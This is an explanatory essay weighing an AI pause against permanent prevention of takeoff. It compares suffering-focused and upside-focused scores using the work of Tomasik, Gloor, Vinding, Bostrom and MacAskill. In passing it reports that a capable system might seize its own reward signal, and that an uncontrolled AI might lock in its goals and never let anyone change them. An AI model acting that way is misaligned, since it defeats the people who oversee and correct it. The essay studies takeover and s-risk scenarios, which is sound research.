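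One suffering-focused writer guessed that a near-ideal colonised future, which contains some suffering but almost as much happiness as possible, is about 40 times less likely than all the colonised futures with much less happiness combined. His own judgement was closer to 100 times, but he moved towards the views of more optimistic people. His main reasons for pessimism were that the future can go badly in many more ways than it can go well, and that competition often pushes people into outcomes that none of them wants. He would raise the chance of a near-ideal future to perhaps 10% if he saw the right kind of progress. His examples included a country ending poverty without serious side effects, many countries banning factory farming, and a breakthrough in alignment research.

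This guess is about happiness, but the downside-focused person needs an estimate of suffering. A galaxy full of machinery that feels nothing has much less happiness than the ideal, and so does a galaxy whose inhabitants lead mildly pleasant lives, but neither would trouble her much. She therefore can't get the −15 in her calculation from odds of 40 to 1 against a near-paradise without also knowing how much suffering the other futures contain.

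The guess may matter more to the upside-focused person. If she scores the near-ideal future at 100 and all the others at 0, an average colonised future is worth about 2.4 to her, more than the 1 she gives an Earth without takeoff. If the other futures averaged −2, it would be worth about 0.5, and she too would prefer no takeoff. Some of the disagreement over prevention is therefore about forecasts, since a sufficiently pessimistic forecast would lead both people to prefer no takeoff.

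Downside-focused people can also disagree about whether to prevent takeoff. The person who gave one miserable life the weight of 50 happy ones would want takeoff to go ahead if she expected 99% of lives in most colonised futures to be happy. Step 5 is therefore too broad, because it applies only to downside-focused people who expect the suffering in colonised space to outweigh the happiness by their own measure.

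### What a future without takeoff would contain

Without takeoff, factory farms might stay open, and most wild animals would still die before they were old enough to reproduce. People would still be cruel to one another, perhaps using more powerful technology to do it. Preventing takeoff would also give up any chance that an aligned AI would end these things. If they continued for millions of years, a score of −1 might be much too high. But the score would have to fall to −15 before the downside-focused person changed her mind about prevention, and it would be hard for suffering on one planet to match suffering across a galaxy.

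Such a future might not stay small even if nobody left Earth. A civilisation could use most of the energy it collected to run digital minds, some of which might suffer. If much simpler programs can feel, it might not need an AI smarter than humans to do this. The result could be far worse than today's Earth, though still tiny in scale compared with the same thing happening around every star.

The suffering discussed so far would come from the actions of humans or their machines. People who work on s-risks call the risk of such suffering a risk "by action". They also recognise risks "by omission", in which astronomical suffering already exists or will arise elsewhere, and nobody from Earth relieves it. Other planets might have animals that live and die much as wild animals do here, or civilisations that torture their prisoners. Only a powerful and compassionate civilisation could help them,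 by going there or by bargaining with whoever was in charge. If humanity never becomes that powerful, it won't be able to help them.

Suffering elsewhere affects the downside-focused person's calculation only where takeoff would change it. Suppose an aligned AI would relieve this suffering and an uncontrolled one would leave it unchanged. If the chance of alignment is 50%, preventing takeoff would remain worthwhile for her unless the aligned AI relieved more than 28 points of suffering elsewhere, nearly three times as much as she expects an aligned future to contain.

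There are reasons to think it would relieve less. Astronomers have found no sign of life beyond Earth, so there may be nobody within reach to help. And a civilisation able to help might not care enough to do so, just as most people today do nothing to help wild animals. So suffering-focused writers tend to consider risks by omission less likely than risks by action. That conclusion could change if astronomers found that life was common.

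Another difficulty with step 4 is that takeoff has to be prevented permanently. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a superintelligent AI might protect its goals for millions or even billions of years, while the achievements of a world without AI would fade as its societies changed or collapsed. The essay describes altruists' impact in such a world as "capped", and treats this as a reason to work on the futures that do contain advanced AI. The cap appeals to supporters of prevention because it also limits how much suffering there can be. But a ban on AI could also fade. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide recommends looking for conditions that would last for a very long time once established, because people can rarely predict the effects of their actions far into the future. An AI that had secured its own goals would be such a condition, but a world that had avoided takeoff so far would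 be one only if something kept preventing takeoff in every later century.

### Whether AI is the right thing to focus on

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding replies point by point to the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay. He agrees that AI poses serious risks but doubts that altruists can do the most good by concentrating on it.

Vinding's main complaint is about the word "intelligence", which the essay defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He thinks people who reason this way often slip into talking about something much narrower, the thinking ability of a single brain or computer. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. What people can achieve depends on the technology of a whole culture, and he finds it extremely difficult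 to imagine some other agent taking control of all of it.

Vinding also points to physical limits. Most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency a couple of times at most. Building more of them takes energy and materials, however clever the builders are. He notes that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable or even declined a little. He is therefore sceptical that AI would cause runaway growth, and he expects machines to keep overtaking people at one task after another, without a sudden jump to general superiority.

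One of his examples is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than a day from only the rules. In 100 games against an older version of Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. He points out that AlphaZero depended on decades of hardware development and years of research. AI has since become useful for far more than board games, so this comparison is weaker now. But a more capable AI would still have to obtain energy and build machines.

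If Vinding is right about growth, takeoff would do less to promote space colonisation than step 1 assumes, and the gap between −15 and −1 would narrow. But the physical limits he describes could also encourage colonisation. A civilisation that cannot get much more out of each unit of energy has to find more energy to keep growing, and nearly all of that energy is in space. Even slow growth could fill a galaxy given enough time.

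Vinding thinks it very plausible that biological humans will not control most of the future, but he says it doesn't follow that altruists should try to influence a small set of AI systems whose goals decide everything. If power instead passed gradually to thousands of machines in firms and government offices, a campaign against takeoff would have no single project to stop and would have to oppose a great deal of ordinary technical progress.

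He asks altruists to think harder about what else they could do with their time and money, and recommends more basic research into priorities, since some serious risks may not have occurred to anyone yet. The gain of 0.14 gives the donor a good reason to fund prevention only if the same money could not prevent more suffering another way.

Tomasik also expected AI to develop gradually, but thought its pace mattered. In his early writing he said he would encourage governments to fund less research on AI and cognitive science. He suspected that 10 to 50 times as much funding could speed up AI research at least 10 times, and he probably wanted less funding so that society would have more time to sort through the issues. This was an argument for delay, and although he hoped that nobody would colonise space, his list of next steps did not include a campaign to prevent takeoff. It began with five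 to ten years of research into which kinds of AI would cause the most suffering and whether suffering reducers should want humans to control AI at all.

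## Whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would contain more suffering

Many people who call for a pause want time to get alignment right. If the pause works, it raises *a*, the chance that takeoff produces an aligned AI. For someone who wants to reduce suffering, this is an improvement only if aligned futures contain less suffering than uncontrolled ones, and Tomasik did not assume that they do.

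The downside-focused person originally scored an aligned future at −10 and an uncontrolled one at −20. With those scores, raising *a* was worth 8 per unit. Suppose she now concludes that an uncontrolled AI would mostly build machinery that feels nothing, and changes the uncontrolled future's score to −5. Raising *a* is then worth −4 per unit, so a pause that raised it from 0.5 to 0.6 would lose 0.4 instead of gaining 0.8.

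She would still favour prevention, because −10 and −5 are both worse than the −1 she gives an Earth without takeoff. So by her values, a pause would do harm if it achieved its purpose and good if it never ended. The two effects would cancel out if the chance of the pause becoming permanent were about 7%.

### Three types of bad outcome

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) divides the AI futures that worry suffering reducers into three types: controlled AI with bad goals, near misses and uncontrolled AI.

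Controlled AI with bad goals does what its makers intended, but they intended something cruel or careless. In one of Gloor's examples, the makers tell the AI to give every living person a planet or a galaxy to rule, with no limits on what happens there. Most of the rulers might be kind, but if one person in a million enjoyed watching others suffer, such people would rule about 8,000 planets or galaxies, and the AI would have no reason to interfere.

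In a near miss, an AI's makers know the dangers and try to avoid them but make a mistake. They might ask for a universe full of happy creatures and describe the conditions that make such creatures happy. If the description has a loophole, the creatures could turn out to be miserable, and the AI would still create as many of them as it could.

Any suffering that an uncontrolled AI causes comes from the workers, simulations and weapons it uses to reach its goals. Gloor compares an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip. The first would turn nearly everything into paperclips, and every computer it built would use up material for more of them. The second could use whole galaxies for other purposes, such as simulating everyone who might one day attack its paperclip. If the simulated attackers could feel, the second AI might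 cause far more suffering.

Gloor therefore worried about reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding it for good results. A very capable system might seize control of its own reward signal, and would then resemble the AI with one paperclip to guard. He was thinking of systems trained only this way, but today's leading models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

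In the formula, controlled AI with bad goals lowers *A* because it is aligned with its makers. The other two types lower *U*. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) describe an AI that has learned society's present values but that nobody can control any longer. It might keep expanding factory farming after people had come to regret it. This AI is harder to classify because it would be aligned with the people who built it but uncontrolled from the point of view of later generations.

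### Why a near miss can be worse than plain failure

An AI whose goal has nothing to do with minds would create them only as tools, and only as many as it needed. To align an AI, developers have to give it a goal that refers to people or other feeling beings, because those are what the developers care about. If that goal includes creating good lives, the AI has a reason to make as many minds as its resources allow, and a small error in its idea of a good life would affect all of them. By contrast, in Gloor's examples of uncontrolled AI, the minds that suffer are never what the AI is trying to produce.

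In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines an AI that fills space with slightly abnormal minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. This could happen if the AI left out some detail of the human brain to save computing power. In a more extreme example, which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI has a perfect description of human values and instructions to maximise them, but a reversed plus or minus sign makes it minimise them instead. A more accurate description would make the result worse, because it would specify more precisely what people hate most.

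People have made similar mistakes. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff whether a security warning in Podesta's email was real. A staff member replied that it was legitimate and that Podesta should change his password immediately, but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

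Sign errors, which reverse an AI's goal, could be especially bad by the standards of suffering reducers. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could, an AI that opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would create as much suffering as possible. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering would then do more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal were more than one in a million. Tomasik called this calculation simplistic. Developers could reduce the risk by having separate teams write the goal and compare their versions. Another safeguard, which Sotala and Gloor take from Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. It would then lack the information to work out which futures people would consider worse than death.

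The risk of a near miss also depends on how much alignment research has been done. Tomasik compares it to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be far from human values, so a near miss would be very unlikely, and with perfect research the AI would not miss at all. The risk is highest somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. A short pause might bring researchers closer to the point of highest risk, and a longer one might take them past it.

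Companies now train AI on human writing and judgements, so even a careless project may produce an AI whose goals involve people. If so, abandoning alignment research could leave the world near the most dangerous part of the curve, and would not restore the low risk at its start.

The downside-focused person can account for near misses by scoring them separately from plain failures. Suppose she scores a near miss at −100, a plain failure at −20 and a success at −10. Turning a plain failure into a success then gains 10 points, and turning one into a near miss loses 80. By her values, alignment research does harm if it causes more than one extra near miss for every eight extra successes.

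Her −100 could be much too low. Tomasik was not convinced that near misses are worse overall than other failures. An AI that had learned most of what people value might not let anyone be eaten alive or tortured, even if it created many depressed minds. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep such torments out of its simulations. A near miss might also leave an AI with such a distorted concept of a feeling mind that it created very few feeling minds. But he thought the rare cases resembling a reversed sign could be bad enough to outweigh all this, and he said he did not know enough to have a firm opinion.

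### Why an aligned AI might prevent suffering

Sotala and Gloor argue that superintelligence could prevent s-risks as well as cause them. A superintelligence might become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can overrule, and could then prevent almost anything. Most people do not want a future full of suffering, so an AI that shared their values should try to prevent one. Sotala and Gloor therefore expect alignment research in general to reduce s-risks.

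Competition is one of the dangers that a singleton could remove. Bostrom considered an economy in which most minds are computer copies of human brains, and the copies work all the time. He pointed out that nobody knows whether happy copies would be the most productive. If anxious copies did more work, a firm that treated its workers kindly would lose business to firms that did not. An aligned AI in charge of everything could forbid the use of anxious copies, or accept a less productive economy.

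Avoiding suffering might not require an AI to give up much of what it values. Gloor imagined an AI that aimed to create as many happy minds as possible but was willing to cooperate with suffering reducers. He suggested that it might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause by giving up no more than 15% of the happy minds.

Sotala and Gloor discuss the argument that people are lazy rather than evil. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than factory farming, the farms could close even if nobody's morals improved. An advanced AI might find many substitutes like this, and people who controlled it could correct the mistakes they noticed.

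### Why human control might not help

Cheaper meat would not protect minds whose suffering people overlook or refuse to count. An AI that cared only about humans might be as indifferent to a suffering robot as the paperclip maker. Leighton and Veldran warn that aligning AI with present values could mean "preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots". Aligning it with some past values would have been worse. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth for fear that the drugs would cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give such views too much weight.

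An aligned future could contain more suffering than an uncontrolled one because people want things that involve minds. Indifference to suffering alone would not make it worse, since an uncontrolled AI would probably be indifferent too. A violent game whose enemies could feel might contain thousands of them for every player. Some people want nature to continue as it is, which includes animals that starve. An uncontrolled AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no use for such games or for wild nature once it had learned what it needed to know.

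People also want their enemies to suffer. The makers of an aligned AI might be religious fundamentalists who wanted to punish sinners, or a government that wanted to punish criminals for much longer than a human lifetime. In the essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have regarded eternal torture as just, and that even liberal people enjoy the misfortunes of politicians they dislike. He also thinks human instincts would rule out the very worst goals, since hardly anyone wants to create as much suffering as possible.

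Even an AI with generous goals could cause suffering if it was in a hurry. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. If an AI aimed to maximise happiness and accepted this figure, it would expect to lose more than 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> potential lives by spending one day designing robots that could not suffer. It might send the robots it already had, even if they could suffer.

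Rival AIs could also pressure an AI that cares about suffering by threatening to create suffering minds, a threat that would not work on an AI that wanted only paperclips. Sotala and Gloor therefore advise caution about making the reduction of suffering an AI's fallback goal, the simpler goal that would take over if its main goal failed a safety check.

Some philosophers worry that aligning AI could involve mistreating it. If a system can feel, its developers might wrong it by deceiving it in tests, making it suffer during training or destroying it when it fails. A long period of careful alignment research might increase this harm, although the harm would affect far fewer minds than a colonised galaxy might contain.

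### Guesses about the balance

Tomasik compared made-up scores for a typical uncontrolled AI and one whose goals came from human values. The units are arbitrary, and suffering counts as negative.

| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human-inspired goals |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and the AI's internal programs | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
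| Nature, preserved or simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | −15 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Attempts to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

The AI with human-inspired goals comes out slightly worse, but a difference of 18 means little when many of the guesses could be wrong by more than that. Tomasik wrote that the analysis had "huge error bars". The sums also leave out near misses, which he discussed separately.

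In a table of his beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gave a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. He gave 53% to the claim that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of alignment research, reduces suffering in the far future, and 72% to the claim that if people or AI with human-inspired goals colonised space, they would cause more suffering than they prevented. He described most of the table's numbers as quick intuitive guesses.

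A credence of 52% does not by itself give a suffering reducer a reason to support alignment research, because it leaves out how much better or worse the aligned future would be. Suppose she thinks there is a 52% chance that an aligned future is better than an uncontrolled one by 10 points, and a 48% chance that it is worse by 15. On average the aligned future is then worse by 2 points, and raising *a* would do harm.

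Pablo Stafforini, a friend of Tomasik's, filled in an earlier version of the table before looking at Tomasik's answers. Stafforini's *My beliefs* gives a probability of 5% to the claim that human-controlled AI would mean less suffering, where Tomasik had put 65%. The wording then concerned what each would believe after ten more years of thought, so Tomasik's later 52% does not necessarily show a change of mind. Stafforini expected an uncontrolled AI to cause no suffering, and a controlled one to cause some suffering and much more happiness. He also thought Tomasik was too willing to count an AI's internal processes as suffering.

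If the downside-focused person shared Stafforini's forecast, she might score an uncontrolled future at 0 and keep the aligned one at −10. Raising *a* would then be worth −8 per unit, instead of the +8 she started with. Stafforini counts happiness and suffering equally, so the same forecast gives him a strong reason to want AI under human control.

### The pause debate

In his 2024 *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding uses Tomasik's 52% to criticise how people argue about pausing AI. He objects to the assumption that the future will be good if humanity keeps control of AI and bad if it loses control. People who assume this often sum up their view in a single number, p(doom), the probability they assign to humanity losing control and going extinct. Vinding argues that for someone who wants to avoid s-risks, either kind of future could be terrible, and it is not clear which would be worse.

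*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes asking the leaders of AI companies for their "P(suffering)" as well. This would bring suffering into the debate, but one number would not show whether controlling AI would reduce it. A company head who answered "10%" might expect all of that risk to come from uncontrolled AI, or all of it from governments with obedient AI. To judge a pause for alignment research, the donor would need a separate estimate for each kind of future and some idea of how bad the suffering would be.

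Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, and thinks a reasonable person could conclude that it is worth doing. But he sees a "roughly equal moral urgency" in preventing horrific futures under human control and under AI control. He expects other work to do more good, including making failures of control less painful, which raises *U* and so helps whether or not *A* is higher.

In a March 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, announced in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a commenter objected that Vinding had not justified this equality. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity, so any suffering it caused would probably be on a much larger scale. The commenter saw this as a massive asymmetry in favour of preventing superintelligence.

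This is a good reason to expect more suffering from a superintelligence than from people who do not have one. But people who controlled a superintelligence would have its power, and could use it to spread their cruelty or indifference across galaxies. The reply therefore supports the view that takeoff is worse than no takeoff, but does not show that uncontrolled AI is worse than aligned AI. A larger scale also does not always mean more suffering. In the same symposium, David Manheim thought the most likely default was an AI that felt nothing and turned the world into something like paperclips.

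Another participant, the AI researcher Tyler John, suggested framing the choice instead as one between ensuring that humans have final control over AI and ensuring that they do good things with it. A pause could help with either. If people spent the pause on alignment research alone, *a* would rise and *A* might stay the same. If they also used it to ban factory farming and agree on protections for digital minds, *A* might rise too.

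Suppose the downside-focused person scores an uncontrolled future at −5, and a pause raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 and *A* from −10 to −4. Her total would improve from −6.2 to about −3.7, although better alignment alone would have lowered it. Tomasik thought it plausible that human values would improve for at least the next few decades. If values got worse instead, a pause might put a more dangerous society in control of the AI.

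## Existential risk: what a delay can gain and what permanent prevention would lose

Many people who want to slow AI worry more about existential risk than about suffering. They think humanity could have a very long and very good future, and that uncontrolled AI could prevent it. A delay also postpones that future, so they need a reason to think the extra safety is worth the wait.

### How little a delay costs

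The usual reason comes from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which begins with what would be lost by waiting. Stars are already burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. Each century of delay in colonising the supercluster would then lose about 10<sup>38</sup> potential lives, or some 10<sup>29</sup> a second. Even if only biological humans could live there, ten billion to a star, the loss would be more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives a second.

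Bostrom concluded that a classical utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of hastening colonisation, because losing the whole future would be vastly worse than losing a little time at its start. This holds even though bringing colonisation forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years. If colonists could use them for one billion, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of the available time, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 1% of the future's expected value. Bostrom estimated that each percentage point of risk reduction would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. On the same reasoning, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

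This exchange rate assumes nothing else goes wrong during the wait. Suppose each year brings a 0.1% chance of a war or an engineered virus ending civilisation for good, and that an aligned AI would remove this danger. The upside-focused person in the table gives an aligned future a 40% chance. For her, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 25 years, and cutting it by a thousandth of a percentage point would justify about nine days.

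Discounting the value of the future by 0.1% a year would have the same effect. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting, since happiness matters just as much whenever it occurs. Some people defend a small discount because predictions about the more distant future are less reliable. With either the yearly danger or the discount, supporters of delay need to show that delaying would reduce the risk appreciably, because they can't rely on the size of the universe to justify a delay that might help only a little.

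Bostrom's argument works for most views on which more good lives make the future better, however far away those lives are, so it does not require utilitarianism. People who care mainly about those alive today have to count the deaths that a delay would allow, and may reach a different conclusion.

### Why the same argument opposes prevention

Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, even if no one dies. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian regime that never falls.

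A civilisation that stayed on Earth forever because it had banned advanced AI could be free and comfortable and still fit the definition of an existential catastrophe. The upside-focused person scores that future at 1 and a future with aligned AI at 100. She would therefore see successful prevention as an existential catastrophe, only slightly better than the uncontrolled AI it was meant to avoid.

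The phrase "astronomical waste" can obscure the difference between delay and permanent prevention. Bostrom used it for the loss from colonising space later. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, points out that other writers often use it for the loss from never colonising space at all. By Bostrom's reckoning, a delay loses a tiny share of the possible value, while never colonising space loses nearly all of it. An argument that humanity can wait millions of years to colonise space therefore does not show that it can give up colonising space altogether.

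People might still colonise space without a takeoff. If this had a 20% chance and went as well as an aligned takeoff, the upside-focused person would raise *N* from 1 to about 21. Lowering *p* by one percentage point would then lose 0.29 instead of 0.49. She would still oppose prevention, but less strongly.

### How much risk of permanence a pause can bear

The upside-focused person would gain 0.8 from a pause that raised *a* from 0.50 to 0.51, but lose 0.49 for each percentage point the pause took off *p*. The pause would therefore be a net loss if it lowered *p* by more than about 0.016, from 0.8 to below 0.784. If the pause became permanent, *p* would fall to 0, so she should reject it if the chance of that is above 2%.

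If a more useful pause raised *a* from 0.5 to 0.6, she could accept a larger risk, 17%, that it would never end. Past moratoriums on other technologies are too few and too varied to show whether the risk for an AI pause is nearer 2% or 17%.

The downside-focused person has no such limit if she keeps her original scores, because she gains whether the pause raises *a* or lowers *p*. The two would therefore disagree about whether the pause should have an expiry date.

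Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people vote to renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations for a definitive agreement started five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

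An expiry date would make an AI pause less likely to continue through neglect. It would do less about Bostrom's reluctant swimmer, because officials who always wanted a little more time could renew the pause each time it was about to expire.

### Whether AI could carry on a valuable civilisation

All these calculations score an uncontrolled future at 0 for the upside-focused person. In 2025 one critic of the usual case for delay argued that utilitarians rarely give a good reason for scores like this. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to colonise space, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation across many galaxies. Yet supporters of delay often reason about AI as they would about an asteroid.

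The critic next argued that utilitarians should not care which species enjoys that future, because they count the welfare of any being that can feel or has preferences. Many effective altruists hold theories of mind on which AIs could be such beings. So a utilitarian who wants to delay AI for the sake of the long-term future should have evidence that AIs would create less value than humans. The critic found very little such evidence in the literature and concluded that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species.

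He accepted that a utilitarian argument for delay could work if AIs turned out to be unable to feel, or if uncontrolled AI would cause immense suffering. He also thought it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone alive, but he saw that as a reason to consider the interests of living people, who might also benefit from getting advanced AI sooner. He compared AI replacing future generations to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

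One reader objected that he had shifted the burden of proof, since nobody knows whether AIs will have any moral value. He answered that this uncertainty includes the possibility that a civilisation of AIs could be much better than a human one. Doubt about whether AIs can feel still matters. If the upside-focused person thinks there is an even chance that they can, and that a civilisation of feeling AIs would be as good as an aligned future, she should score the uncontrolled future at 50.

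With that score, raising *a* by one percentage point gains her only 0.4, while lowering *p* by one point loses her 0.74. A pause that raised *a* by one point would be a net loss if its chance of becoming permanent exceeded about 0.7%. The critic's argument therefore weakens the case for delay and strengthens the case against prevention.

Other readers replied that human generations share most of their values through common genes and culture, but that AIs would not share them, so a universe run by AIs would be worse by human standards. The critic asked whose standards these were, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how biased the argument sounds. He also pointed out that real AIs will learn from human data, so their values will not be arbitrary.

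A utilitarian can accept this and still prefer aligned AI, because it is more likely than uncontrolled AI to create good lives on purpose. This reason does not depend on favoring any species. It is weaker if uncontrolled AIs pick up a concern for good lives from human writing, or if humans would use most of the galaxies for something other than creating good lives.

Some supporters of delay accept that they value humanity for its own sake. One reader said he would rather human civilisation continued than have an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. The critic doubted that most people care much about the species as such. He imagined two futures. In the first, everyone lives for a hundred years in utopia, then humanity dies out painlessly and sentient aliens take over. In the second, everyone alive suffers for two years and dies painfully, and new humans replace them. He expected most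 people to choose the first.

They probably would, but they would be weighing a century of happiness against two years of misery. Someone could care a good deal about humanity's survival and still decide that it was not worth that sacrifice.

### Who would lose from extinction

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates two things that could be bad about extinction by AI. "Going Extinct" is the process, in which more than eight billion people might die in terror. "Being Extinct" is the state afterwards, when nobody is left. Nearly everyone agrees that suffering and early death would make the process bad, but people disagree about whether the state would be bad.

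According to what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Suppose a superintelligence used honest arguments to convince everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity died out over 120 years. If nobody suffered or died early, then on these views nothing bad would have happened. Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and doubts that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. But Torres thinks a violent extinction would be worse than people can imagine, partly because those dying could not console themselves with the thought that others would live on.

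On further-loss views, a world without people is also bad in itself, even if it comes about gently. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of the last 1% would prevent all future generations from existing. Classical utilitarians count the loss of the happy lives those generations would have had. Others would regret the end of art and science, or the loss of the only beings in the known universe that can act for moral reasons.

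Pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be better than one with people in it, but most of them reject killing people to bring it about. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

These views also lead to different judgements about preventing takeoff. A further-loss theorist who counts future happy lives would see it as a huge loss if humanity stayed on Earth forever. An equivalence theorist can reason that people who never exist lose nothing by this, and would judge prevention by its effects on the people who do exist, such as the dangers they would avoid and the cures they would miss.

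Torres also shows that two people who both want to avoid "human extinction" may want different things. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. This would include a superintelligence, so under his definition an AI that killed every human being would not have made humanity extinct. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count non-biological descendants as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. A person who wants *Homo sapiens* to survive might join a campaign with someone who wants a worthy successor, and find that they disagree once such a successor looks possible.

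### Leaving the choice to wiser successors

Someone who can't decide between an upside-focused and a downside-focused view might want to leave the question to later generations. According to this option-value argument, if humanity survives, its descendants will have had more time to think, and they can still decide not to colonise space if they conclude that the risk of suffering is too great. Extinction can't be reversed. Some effective altruists have argued that even a 1% credence in an upside-focused view would therefore be enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

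The same reasoning favours a delay over an immediate takeoff or permanent prevention. After a takeoff, an AI with the wrong goals might never let anyone change them, and a ban that nobody could lift would also take the choice away from later generations.

One suffering-focused objection is that the option is least useful where bad futures are most likely. Careful and compassionate descendants who controlled the future would already have avoided most terrible outcomes. The danger lies mainly in futures where nobody like that is in control, and where nobody would therefore use the option well. If nine-tenths of the expected suffering lies in those futures, even perfect decisions by wise descendants could prevent at most a tenth of it.

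The option still has some value despite the objection. Careful descendants might face some risks, and they might discover considerations nobody has thought of yet or find more suffering to relieve elsewhere in the universe than anyone now expects.

How much this helps the case for a pause depends on how the pause would end. If a public body lifted it after years of debate, people might have used the time to become wiser. But if it ended because one company had secretly built a more capable AI, the delay would have kept the choice open for that company, which shouldn't be the one to make it.

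### How good a future is worth surviving for

The option-value argument assumes that survivors could choose well. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks they probably would not choose anything close to the best future by default. He distinguishes Surviving, the chance that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the value of the future if we do.

For illustration, he puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the best feasible future, which is close to his own view. Removing all risk to survival would raise Surviving by 20 percentage points, but with Flourishing still at 10%, the gain would be 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

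These figures measure the size of each problem, but a donor also needs to know how much her money could do about each. MacAskill thinks Flourishing gets less attention than survival but is probably harder to improve, so he places the two only "in the same ballpark" of priority.

In the formula, better surviving futures mean a higher *A*. The upside-focused person gains 0.4 for each point added to *A*, so making aligned futures 2% better is worth as much to her as raising *a* by one percentage point. If a pause raised *a* by one point and people used the time to make aligned futures 10% better, she could accept an 11% chance that the pause becomes permanent, instead of 2%.

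*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same distinction more formally. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes *P*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>0</sub> to *K*<sub>1</sub> gains:

(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving future better. In one of the paper's examples, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0 but make all later civilisation 5% worse. If *K* starts at 100, the first term is a gain of 1 point and the second is a loss of 5, but someone who cared only about existential risk would still support the government.

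Caring only about existential risk would make sense if every future were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. One argument for this view is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually discover what matters and pursue it. But the paper argues that an immortal dictator might discover what was right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares very differently.

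Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. A hundred billion people living wonderfully happy lives might be close to that limit, in which case filling galaxies would add little. If people could reach such a future without takeoff, the upside-focused person might score *N* at 80 and keep her other figures. She would then favour prevention, because an average takeoff scores 50 for her. To give *N* that score, she would have to believe that an Earth without takeoff would on average be nearly a utopia, and would stay one.

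The paper points out that even if goodness stops increasing at about the scale of one happy planet, badness seems to have no such limit, since ten times as many tortured beings seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, even a minuscule chance of galaxies full of suffering could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this would be downside-focused as defined here, even if she had started out hoping for utopia.

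Decisions made around takeoff could determine how good the future is for a very long time. An AI told to enforce a constitution could keep copies of itself and check them against the original, so the constitution might never change. The first groups to settle other stars might hold them permanently, because attacking across such distances could be much harder than defending. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers it at least as likely that values or institutions will become fixed in some such way this century as that humanity will go extinct.

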